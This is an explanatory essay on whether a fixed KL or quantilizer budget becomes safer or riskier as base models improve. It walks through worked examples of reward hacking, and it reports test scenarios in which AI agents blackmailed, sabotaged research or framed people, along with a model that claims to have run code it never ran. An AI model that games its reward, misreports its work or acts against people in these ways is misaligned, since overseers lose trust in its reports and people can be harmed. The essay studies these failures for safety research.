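# Do stronger base models make a fixed conservatism budget safer or riskier?

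## What a conservatism budget is and how the two arguments run

A conservatism budget is a limit on how far training or selection may move an AI system away from a starting model that its developers trust. Developers set such limits because the score they optimise only approximates what they want, and optimising it hard enough tends to produce behaviour that scores well but is useless. Starting models keep getting stronger, and there are plausible arguments both that an unchanged limit then makes the finished system safer and that it makes the system riskier. Which is right depends partly on what kind of limit the developer fixes and partly on what "stronger" means.

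### Models, rewards and exploits

A base model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. It continues text and does not, by itself, behave like an assistant. In a lecture, the researcher Nathan Lambert gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a document with that opening might. Post-training is all the training done after the base model is built. It usually starts with fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

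*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes two reward functions. The true reward expresses what the designers want. The agent optimises a proxy reward, which only approximates the true reward because human preferences are too complex to write down exactly. For a coding agent, the proxy might be the number of automatic tests its code passes. For a chatbot, it is often a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would choose.

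An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. For example, Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a system that maximised its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in a small circle to hit the same boost. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention language models that produce very long answers where people would prefer a short one. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds meaningless repetition and correct final answers that rest on faulty intermediate steps.

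A little optimisation against an imperfect proxy usually helps, but a lot can hurt. Gao and colleagues measured this by using a large reward model in place of human judges, training smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimising language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose to a peak and then fell. This decline is the main reason for limiting optimisation, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly introduces the limit as protection against a policy that exploits the reward model's errors. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a different reason. Even a perfect reward would push a model towards producing its single best answer every time, so its variety collapses without some constraint keeping it close to the original model. The paper also records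 an older name for this approach, "conservative fine-tuning".

The reference policy is the model that the trained model is kept close to. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is most often the instruction-tuned model, which is the base model after fine-tuning on examples, rather than the base model itself. So a stronger base model changes the reference policy only through that fine-tuning, which can also add or remove behaviors.

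### Counting departure in nats

Most limits of this kind use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy π and a reference policy ρ,

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(x) · ln(π(x)/ρ(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. In words: draw answers from the new policy, work out how many times likelier each one has become, take the natural logarithm, and average. The unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

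The arithmetic is easiest with only two outcomes. Suppose the reference policy shows some behaviour with probability p, and training raises that probability to y. The formula becomes

KL = y · ln(y/p) + (1 − y) · ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)).

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same expression and gives its two extreme values, zero when nothing has changed and ln(1/p) when the behaviour becomes certain. At the upper value, the second term is zero and the behaviour is exactly 1/p times as likely as before. Making one side of a fair coin certain therefore takes ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. Making a behaviour certain takes 6.9 nats if it initially appears once in a thousand answers, and 13.8 nats if it appears once in a million. Every tenfold drop in starting probability adds 2.3 nats.

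This quantity, ln(1/p), is how much of the budget a behaviour uses. When many answers show the behaviour, it is the minimum. Training achieves this minimum by scaling up the probabilities of all those answers in the same proportion, and uses more of the budget if it favours some of them over others.

KL divergence is an average, though, so a budget far too small to make an exploit certain can still allow it to happen a hundred times more often. For the behaviour that starts at one in a thousand, making it certain takes 6.9 nats, but raising it to one in ten takes only about 0.37. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that very small but well-targeted changes could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

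At the other extreme, no finite budget allows a behaviour whose starting probability is exactly zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) concludes from this that KL-regularised training only reweights responses the starting model already supports. Language models give nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so in practice the budget a behaviour needs depends on how small its starting probability is.

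### What a developer can hold fixed

"The same limit" can refer to several different settings, and they do not react alike when the model underneath them changes.

A hard budget is a ceiling on total KL divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) formalizes this as choosing, among all distributions within a set divergence of the original model, the one with the highest expected reward. Its ceiling grows in proportion to the length of the text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) instead applies one ceiling to everything an agent does over its lifetime. A budget means little without the period it covers, because five nats for each answer adds up to 5,000 nats over a thousand answers.

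A penalty coefficient, usually written β, sets how much extra reward justifies each further nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. Training maximises the reward minus β times that divergence. The optimal policy under this rule, given by Korbak and colleagues, multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e², or about 7.4. The total divergence results from this calculation and has no preset limit.

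*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, either keeps β constant or varies it during training to reach a chosen KL value. Only the second option behaves like a budget. Lambert reports that a KL penalty is still the most popular form of regularisation in 2026, so many supposed limits in practice penalise KL without capping it. Developers choose the penalty coefficient by trial. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results in human ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. A value tuned on one model and reward may not suit another. The direction of the effect is less in doubt, at least in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which associates smaller penalties with more reward hacking (exploiting a proxy).

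A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in a reference distribution by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the central result, which limits the expected harm that the proxy reward leaves out. If the quantilizer draws from the top 10%, that expected harm is at most 10 times what it would be under the reference distribution. For the top 1%, it is at most 100 times.

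Discarding everything outside the top fraction q and rescaling the rest makes any one action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If no action has a negative cost, the expected cost can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1/q. This bound holds whichever actions are harmful, so the method is attractive because designers need not foresee the exploits. A quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is at most ln(1/q) nats, or 4.6 for the top 1%.

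Taylor and Carey both set out limits to the guarantee. It assumes that the proxy overestimates true performance, and Carey shows that a quantilizer has no guarantee if the proxy can underestimate it without bound. The guarantee also weakens with repetition, because ten successive decisions, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times more likely than under the reference distribution. The bound is also relative to that distribution, so if a stronger one does twice the expected harm, the permitted harm doubles.

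Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The system draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them with the proxy reward and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the resulting KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had given as the exact value. In their counterexample, two answers are equally likely and one is better. However large n becomes, best-of-n can only make the better answer certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. In that case, 1,000 samples give about 5.9 nats and 60,000 give about 10. Like the quantilizer, best-of-n limits how much likelier any answer can become. An answer must be among the n draws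 to be chosen, so its probability can rise by a factor of at most n.

Finally, a developer might set a fixed allowance for how much the agent's actions may change its surroundings, commonly measured against what would have happened had the agent done nothing. That comparison does not involve a base model. A stronger model may find cleverer ways to use the allowance, but its starting probabilities do not make the limit looser or tighter, and much of the reasoning about how much of a budget different behaviours use does not apply.

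### Three senses of "stronger"

A stronger model may have more parameters, predict unseen text with less error, or be more able at tasks such as writing working software. These properties usually rise together, but evidence about one may not apply to the others. More training data can improve prediction without changing the model's size, and post-training can improve task performance without improving prediction of ordinary text.

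The distinction between prediction and ability matters here because how much of the budget a behaviour uses depends on the probability the base model gives it, while finding a flaw in a grader depends on ability. Model size is only a proxy for either. Better prediction doesn't automatically favour good conduct, because a better predictor gives each kind of text a probability closer to its true frequency, and human writing contains plenty of corner-cutting.

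### The optimistic argument

1. Good behaviour costs less in a stronger model.
2. The budget that this frees is not spent on exploits.
3. Exploits do not get cheaper as fast as good behaviour does.

If all three premises hold, a stronger model reaches good behaviour after less optimisation against a flawed score, so an unchanged limit becomes safer. The claim about good behaviour draws on the common view of post-training as elicitation, which means it brings out what is already in the base model. The opening chapter of Lambert's book (Manning) says that base models have latent potential that post-training extracts. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a stronger version of this view.

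A fixed budget is not necessarily safer just because good behaviour requires less of it. Suppose the budget is 10 nats and the amount needed for good behaviour falls from 7 to 2. The unused part grows from 3 nats to 8, and maximising the proxy reward does not favour leaving it unused. It might still go unused if developers stop training once the behaviour is good enough, or if no exploit scores better than good behaviour. Those conditions depend on the developers and the grader, and a stronger base model does not bring them about.

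### The pessimistic argument

1. The proxy reward has exploits that score better than good behaviour, so optimisation favours them.
2. Stronger models locate those exploits with less search.
3. Stronger models already give those exploits more probability, before any optimisation begins.

The argument needs the existence of exploits and only one of the other two premises. Either way, the same budget buys more exploitation.

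Under blind sampling, a behaviour with probability p takes 1/p tries on average to appear, so its probability determines how much search is needed to find it. A model that can reason about how the grader works, or learn from failed attempts, can find an exploit much sooner than it would by repeated guessing.

Marklund and colleagues make the starkest case about ability. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed proxy over outcomes brings about catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Their agent maximises the proxy outright, with full knowledge of its environment and nothing tying it to a reference policy, so the theorem supports the worry but doesn't establish what happens under a budget. Cohen and colleagues do study a KL limit, and they focus on the probabilities the model starts with. A model that has learned to imitate trusted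 people must leave some probability on actions those people would never take, because it cannot rule them out in a new situation. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability.

Both sides can accept that good behaviour needs less of the budget when the base model is stronger. They disagree about how much it needs relative to exploits. The budget a behaviour needs depends on the logarithm of its probability under the base model, so the reduction depends on the ratio by which that probability rises. A stronger model might raise good behaviour from one answer in ten to one in two, which reduces the budget it needs by 1.6 nats, and raise an exploit from one in a billion to one in a million, which reduces the budget it needs by 6.9 nats. A tester who read a few thousand answers from each model would probably never see the exploit.

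## How little training a stronger model needs to behave well

The optimistic argument assumes that a stronger model needs less of the budget to behave well. Most of the evidence for this measures how many examples, trained parameters or bits of instruction it takes to turn a text predictor into a competent assistant, not how many nats of the budget that uses. The numbers of examples, parameters and bits can be very small, and in one family of models they shrink as the models get bigger. However, nearly all the tests involve mathematics and similar skills, and the experiments on conduct are harder to interpret.

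### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues stated the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026), and that alignment only teaches the model which formats to use with people. Zhou and colleagues' evidence was that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples turned a pre-trained model into a strong follower of instructions. Current models see trillions of tokens in pre-training, so a thousand examples add almost nothing to the data they train on.

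Lin and colleagues (2024) got base models to follow instructions without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts a carefully written prompt before each question, with an explanation of the task and a few worked examples, and the model continues the pattern. If a prompt is enough, the model presumably had the ability already.

Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Nathan Lambert called the superficial alignment hypothesis incomplete. They took it to predict that a little fine-tuning should bring performance to its ceiling, but on many tasks scores keep rising with more training. Part of the problem was that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", or said how much training still counts as superficial.

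### Adaptation as a short program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to settle the argument by defining its terms. They treat a task T as a set of inputs plus a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score. They then let the program use a model's weights θ free of charge:

C(T at score δ | θ) = min { length of P : P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }.

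The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a pre-trained model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short ones and used their lengths as upper bounds. Each program consists of a Python script and the data it needs, which may be a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or the weights of a small add-on to the model. The length excludes standard software libraries and the data and computing used to search for the program, so it is a poor guide to how much optimisation was needed.

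Before any adaptation, the base models in the study, which have 3 to 32 billion parameters, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school math word problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Depending on the method, the script alone takes up 2,832 or 3,704 of those bits, which leaves at most about 1,500 for a prompt or training examples. That is too few to teach arithmetic, but enough to establish that the text should continue with a worked solution and an answer, which a base model has no particular reason to assume.

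Translation from English to French went similarly. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. The models needed far longer programs to follow precise instructions, such as a ban on commas, and reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

Including the target score in the definition also deals with much of the critics' objection. A 151-kilobyte program gets Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and none of the much longer programs improved on that substantially. So a short program can produce the first large gain, but the last few points may require a far longer one. Each camp was right about part of this relationship between program length and score. The last few points matter more for safety than for a mathematics benchmark, since few people would accept an agent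 that behaves well 78% of the time.

The same study compares models before and after post-training. The pre-trained version of Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on instruction following. After post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made very little difference. Some of that drop may be due to the post-training data, which included training material for both tests. The drop still matters for budgets, because developers usually measure KL divergence from an instruction-tuned model. Fine-tuning has already made much of the desired behaviour reachable with few bits, so the base model's strength may be only part of the reason so few are needed.

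The comparison is only weak evidence that larger models need shorter programs. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all its weights, to reach its best GSM8K score. Olmo3-7B scored higher with a program one ten-thousandth that size. But different organisations trained the two models on different data, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from size.

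### Thirteen parameters

A cleaner comparison of sizes comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They started from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common technique that freezes a model's weights and trains small add-on matrices, typically with millions of parameters. Their own version, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ.

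The matrices U, Σ and V come from a decomposition of W that picks out its main directions, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₖ, and many layers can share the same ones. Changing a single number can therefore affect a large part of the network.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, with four attempts per problem and a reward for an exactly correct answer. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Fine-tuning on example answers did much worse, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. They attribute the gap to the incidental wording in example solutions, all of which fine-tuning tries to fit, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant to the task.

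Larger models in the Qwen2.5-Instruct family needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute terms, to reach 95% of the performance achieved by training every parameter. On six mathematics tests, training 16 parameters in the 3-billion-parameter model recovered 29% of the average gain from full training, while training 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model recovered 66%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a trillion-parameter model might need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks.

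This result has several caveats. The models were already instruction-tuned, so much of the adaptation had happened before the 13 parameters were trained. The size of the headline gain is also uncertain. In the paper's table of results on the six tests, which takes its baselines from earlier work, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 parameters adds less than four points. Qwen models needed about ten times fewer trained parameters than Meta's Llama models to reach the same performance, but Morris and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen may have met similar problems in pre-training. If so, Qwen needed fewer parameters partly because it was already familiar with the test. The researchers also note that the training may mainly have taught the model to write longer answers, which is known to help in mathematics, and that their findings may not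 carry over to other fields.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever enables a model to do things its base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly doesn't. In their tests, the base models solved at least as many problems as the trained versions when given enough attempts at each. Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that models trained for longer did solve problems that the base model failed no matter how many times it tried.

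The KL divergence counted against the budget depends on how probable the final answers were under the reference policy, so it is the same whether training sharpened an old skill or built a new one. An ability that seems to be missing after a few hundred attempts may just have a very small starting probability.

### Eliciting and teaching

Scores alone rarely show whether training brought out an old ability or taught a new one, because a model with a hidden skill and a model without it can both score zero before training and do well afterwards. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes to distinguish the two cases by how much information the model has to absorb during training.

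Their measure works as follows. Go through the training examples once, in order. Before each update, record the model's loss on the next label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Add these losses up. Then subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of fresh examples:

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final loss on test data).

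Excess description length (EDL) is the total loss over the course of training minus the loss the finished model would have over the same number of examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the loss falls from 3 nats per label to 0.5. If it falls after ten examples, the total is 525 nats, the finished model's loss is 500, and the EDL is 25. If it falls after 600 examples, the EDL is 1,500. The early drop suggests that training elicited an ability the model already had, and the late drop suggests that training taught it a new one. If the labels are random, there is nothing general to learn, and the EDL stays close to zero however long the training runs.

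A single example can greatly improve performance when the model only needs to learn which of its existing skills to use. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models and reports that a few bits in a single example can bring a model to a large fraction of its maximum performance, and that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counts how many parameters need training, starting from models that have only been pre-trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap to full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%.

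The most useful evidence for the optimistic premise comes from an intervention by Donoway and colleagues. They report that teaching a model a relevant skill in advance, multiplication, turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and cut the information it required by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is causal evidence that what a model has already learned determines how much more training it needs. Stronger models have usually learned more, so it's reasonable to expect them to need little training on more tasks. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning so far, and Donoway and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work.

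### A small update can be a large departure

This evidence doesn't directly support the premise, because a small update doesn't imply a small KL divergence. Program length and parameter counts describe the change to the model, while KL divergence describes the change in what the model writes. Converting bits to nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats) doesn't remove that difference.

Changing a single parameter can move a model's outputs far from the reference policy. A language model gives every candidate token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If all the scores are multiplied by one very large number, the model will always choose the most probable token. If that token originally had a probability of 0.7 at each step, a 300-token answer now lies 300 × ln(1/0.7), or about 107 nats, from the reference policy. Conversely, swapping two neurons inside the network along with all their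 connections would change many weights but leave the outputs exactly the same.

EDL can mislead in the same way, especially since it can also be measured in nats. In the example above, the quick learner and the slow learner both go from a loss of 3 to a loss of 0.5. If the finished model's probabilities match the data, its KL divergence from the starting model is the difference between those losses, 2.5 nats per label, in both cases, even though the EDLs differ by a factor of 60. EDL reflects how much training it took to get there, which matters a great deal for the cost of training but is irrelevant to a ceiling on KL divergence.

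Morris and colleagues don't report how far their trained models moved from the starting model. Their GSM8K runs had no KL penalty. They mention a negligible KL divergence, but it is between the copy of the model used for training and the copy used for generating answers, as a check on the software. Reinforcement learning may well favour solutions close to the starting model, an idea known as RL's Razor, but that would be a property of the training method, regardless of model size.

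Accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of the minimum KL divergence needed for a given improvement. If we treat accuracy as the probability of a correct answer, the two-outcome formula for KL divergence shows that an improvement from 76% to 91% requires at least 0.08 nats per answer. The true figure could be far higher, because the average can include questions that the model almost never got right. If the whole gain came from 15% of questions that the model initially had a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly, and training made the right answer certain, the average would be about 2 nats.

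The same method gives a crude test of the premise. Full training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average score across the six mathematics tests from 32.7% to 48.0%, which requires at least 0.05 nats. The 7-billion-parameter model starts at 40.3%, so reaching 48.0% requires at least 0.012 nats, about three quarters less. That supports the premise for mathematics, although both amounts are lower bounds rather than measurements, and both are tiny compared with a budget of several nats.

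### Conduct is harder than arithmetic

The problems in a mathematics benchmark have right answers, and the model has seen many correct solutions, whereas good conduct means avoiding harmful shortcuts in situations the developers may never have thought of. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, provides the most detailed evidence on how much training that takes.

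The tests were fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could serve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an already post-trained model, misbehaved in 22% of them on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved properly, 30 million tokens in total, reduced the rate only to 15%. The demonstrations were very close to the test and the model already behaved well most of the time, yet this small improvement took far more than 1,000 examples or 26 bytes.

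The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such data. Kutasov and colleagues matched that result with just 3 million tokens of quite different data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The improvement depended on the content of the data rather than the amount. Without the last step in preparing it, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate was 19%.

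The whole improvement could be small in nats. Going from 78% good conduct to 99% takes at least 0.2 nats per scenario, which is more than the 0.08 for the arithmetic result but roughly the same order of magnitude. The arithmetic result took 13 parameters, while the improvement in conduct took millions of tokens of carefully written text. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding examples that move the model in the right direction, and a KL budget does not limit that effort.

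Passing the test was also a poor predictor of good behaviour elsewhere. Training on scenarios like those in the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits. Training on the advice data did better on the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, similarly says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

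Laboratories have also reported different results on how long the effects of such training last. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less hopeful result for documents added between pre-training and post-training. Misaligned documents made the model worse in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The two results don't contradict each other outright, because the recipes and models differ, but they make it risky to assume that good behaviour brought out with little training will survive further training.

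Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale with model size. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some evidence. In that study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Short training runs can therefore improve conduct, at least where a benchmark already measures the problem. But the methods may need just as much training on larger models, whereas the premise is that they should need less. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

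The distinction between elicitation and teaching seems to apply to conduct, but it doesn't favour good conduct. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a small random share of the available parameters. Under this restriction, models picked up a behaviour more readily if they already had it in some hidden form. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, but only in response to unusual prompts. Updating 5% of a LoRA adapter's parameters produced 64% of the effect of updating all of them. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in this model, updating 5% produced none of the full effect.

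Kane and colleagues developed this to audit models for hidden faults, and they don't compare weaker models with stronger ones. Their results suggest that if a disposition takes little training to bring out, the model already has it, whether the disposition is good or bad. Narrow training can also have harmful effects well beyond its examples, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour produces others.

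A stronger model can also reduce the training needed for good behaviour by no more than the amount the weaker model needs. For a model that behaves well in 78% of test scenarios, that is only 0.25 nats per scenario if training uses no more of the budget than it has to. The possible reduction is larger for long tasks. If an agent makes 100 independent decisions and each is sound with probability 0.99, all of them are sound only 37% of the time, and making that certain takes about 1 nat. Raising the probability for each decision to 0.999 lowers this to 0.1 nats. Large reductions are possible only where good behaviour is still rare under the reference policy, and fine-tuning has usually made it common before anyone starts measuring how much of the budget is used.

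## What each kind of fixed setting allows when good behaviour gets cheaper

Even if a stronger base model makes good behaviour much more likely before optimisation begins, the optimistic argument still needs its second premise, that the budget this frees does not go to exploits. Whether it does depends mostly on which setting the developer keeps fixed. In the example below, the same improvement in the starting model makes an exploit 30 times rarer under a fixed penalty coefficient but three times more common under a fixed hard budget.

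### An example with three behaviours

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a system can respond to a request in three ways. A neutral answer scores 0 on the proxy reward, good behaviour scores 1 and an exploit scores 2. Under the reference policy, good behaviour has a probability of 1% in a weak model and 50% in a strong one. The exploit has a probability of one in a million in both, and neutral answers make up the rest. "Weak" and "strong" refer only to these starting probabilities, because the example leaves out differences in skill.

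Making good behaviour certain takes ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, in the weak model and 0.7 nats in the strong one. Making the exploit certain takes 13.8 nats in both models.

With a penalty coefficient β, training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(x)·r(x) − β · Σ π(x)·ln(π(x)/ρ(x)),

where r is the proxy reward, ρ is the reference policy and the probabilities must sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the answer in a few lines. Add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(x), and set the result to zero:

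r(x) − β·(ln(π(x)/ρ(x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranged, this says that ln π(x) equals ln ρ(x) + r(x)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials and rescaling gives

π(x) = ρ(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers.

At β = 0.2, the formula leaves the weight of neutral answers unchanged, multiplies the weight of good behaviour by e⁵ (about 148) and that of the exploit by e¹⁰ (about 22,000). In the weak model, the resulting weights are 0.99, 1.48 and 0.022, so the exploit's share of the total is 0.9%. In the strong model, they are 0.5, 74.2 and 0.022, so the exploit's share is 0.03%.

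A hard budget gives the same formula, except that β is whatever value makes the KL divergence equal the ceiling. For a ceiling of 5 nats, that value is 0.136 in the weak model and 0.079 in the strong one. The quantilizer ranks the exploit first and fills the rest of its top 1% with good behaviour, so the exploit has a probability of 0.000001/0.01, or 0.01%.

The table shows the final probability of the exploit. In the last column, the strong model gives the exploit a starting probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million.

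| Setting held fixed | Weak model | Strong model | Strong model, likelier exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty coefficient of 0.2 | 0.9% | 0.03% | 23% |
| Hard budget of 5 nats | 13% | 38% | 78% |
| Hard budget of 0.7 nats | 0.1% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 10% |

The settings are not equally strict, so comparisons are more useful within a row than between rows. Under the 5-nat budget, good behaviour also ends up less common in the strong model than in the weak one (62% versus 82%), although it started out 50 times as common in the strong model.

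### A fixed price and a fixed distance

The looseness of the 5-nat limit explains only part of the difference between the first two rows. A coefficient of 0.2 moves the weak model by 2.1 nats, so a hard budget of 2.1 nats would have produced the same policy, with the exploit at 0.9%. When the strong model replaces the weak one, the exploit falls to 0.03% if the developer keeps the coefficient, but rises to 14% if the developer keeps the 2.1-nat budget.

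A fixed coefficient, β, sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images, states that at the optimum the odds between two outputs are their reference odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). In the example, the odds of the exploit against good behaviour start at 1 to 10,000 in the weak model and 1 to 500,000 in the strong one. Training multiplies both by 148, so the odds remain 50 times lower in the strong model.

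The strong model moves only 0.65 nats, and it leaves the nats it no longer needs unused because the penalty for using them would exceed the reward gained. Going from certain good behaviour to a certain exploit would add one point of reward but take another 13.1 nats, which carry a penalty of 2.6 points at this penalty rate.

A hard budget does not penalize movement below the ceiling. As long as some answer scores better than the current average, using more of the budget raises the proxy reward, so the best policy uses all of it. The KL formula is a sum with one term for each behaviour, so it shows how the 5 nats are divided. In the weak model, good behaviour accounts for 3.6 nats and the exploit for 1.5 (the neutral term is slightly negative). In the strong model, good behaviour accounts for 0.1 and the exploit for 4.9.

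A hard budget does provide one guarantee that doesn't depend on good behaviour. Five nats can raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to a probability of at most 41%, whatever the rewards are. The weak model stays far below that maximum because good behaviour uses the same nats and needs many of them. The strong model, at 38%, is almost at the maximum. So the difficulty of reaching good behaviour was part of what protected the weak model, and a better starting model removes that protection.

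The quantilizer's result is the same for both models because it makes the exploit at most 100 times as likely as before in each. Best-of-n sampling works similarly. With 100 samples, it chooses the exploit whenever the exploit appears among them, which happens about 0.01% of the time with either model. For both methods, a base model in which good behaviour is more common makes the system more useful if that behaviour was too rare before, but does not change how often the exploit occurs.

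### What is left of the optimistic argument

With a fixed coefficient, the second premise of the optimistic argument no longer needs a separate defence. The argument then depends on the third premise, that the starting probability of exploits rises more slowly than that of good behaviour. In the example, the exploit's starting probability could rise 30-fold, to about three in 100,000, before the strong model became as bad as the weak one. The last column of the table assumes a thousandfold rise, which raises the exploit's final probability from 0.03% to 23%.

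With a hard budget, the third premise is not enough. The exploit needs no fewer nats in the second column than in the first, yet the result is worse. For the strong model to be as safe as the weak one at 5 nats, its exploit would have to start out several billion times rarer. A developer who expects stronger models to be safer under the same budget is relying on something else to keep the spare nats from being used.

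The obvious remedy is to lower the budget as good behaviour requires less of it. At 0.7 nats, just above what the strong model needs to behave well, good behaviour is nearly certain and the exploit's final probability is 0.2%. With the same budget, the weak model would behave well only 28% of the time. This supports a modified version of the optimistic argument, in which stronger models are safer because they allow a smaller budget.

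However, setting the strong model's budget at 1 nat instead of 0.7 raises the exploit's probability from 0.2% to 3.5%. A developer would therefore need to know fairly accurately how much of the budget good behaviour requires, and that amount differs from task to task. If the exploit's probability is already one in a thousand, even the tighter budget lets it reach 6%.

Much the same reasoning applies to an allowance for side effects, which isn't measured in nats. If a stronger model can do its task with less disruption, an agent that maximises its proxy reward within the allowance has more of it left for exploits. If a penalty instead reduces the reward for every bit of disruption, the agent leaves the rest of the allowance unused unless an exploit adds more reward than its penalty removes. An exploit with no measurable side effects fits within any allowance.

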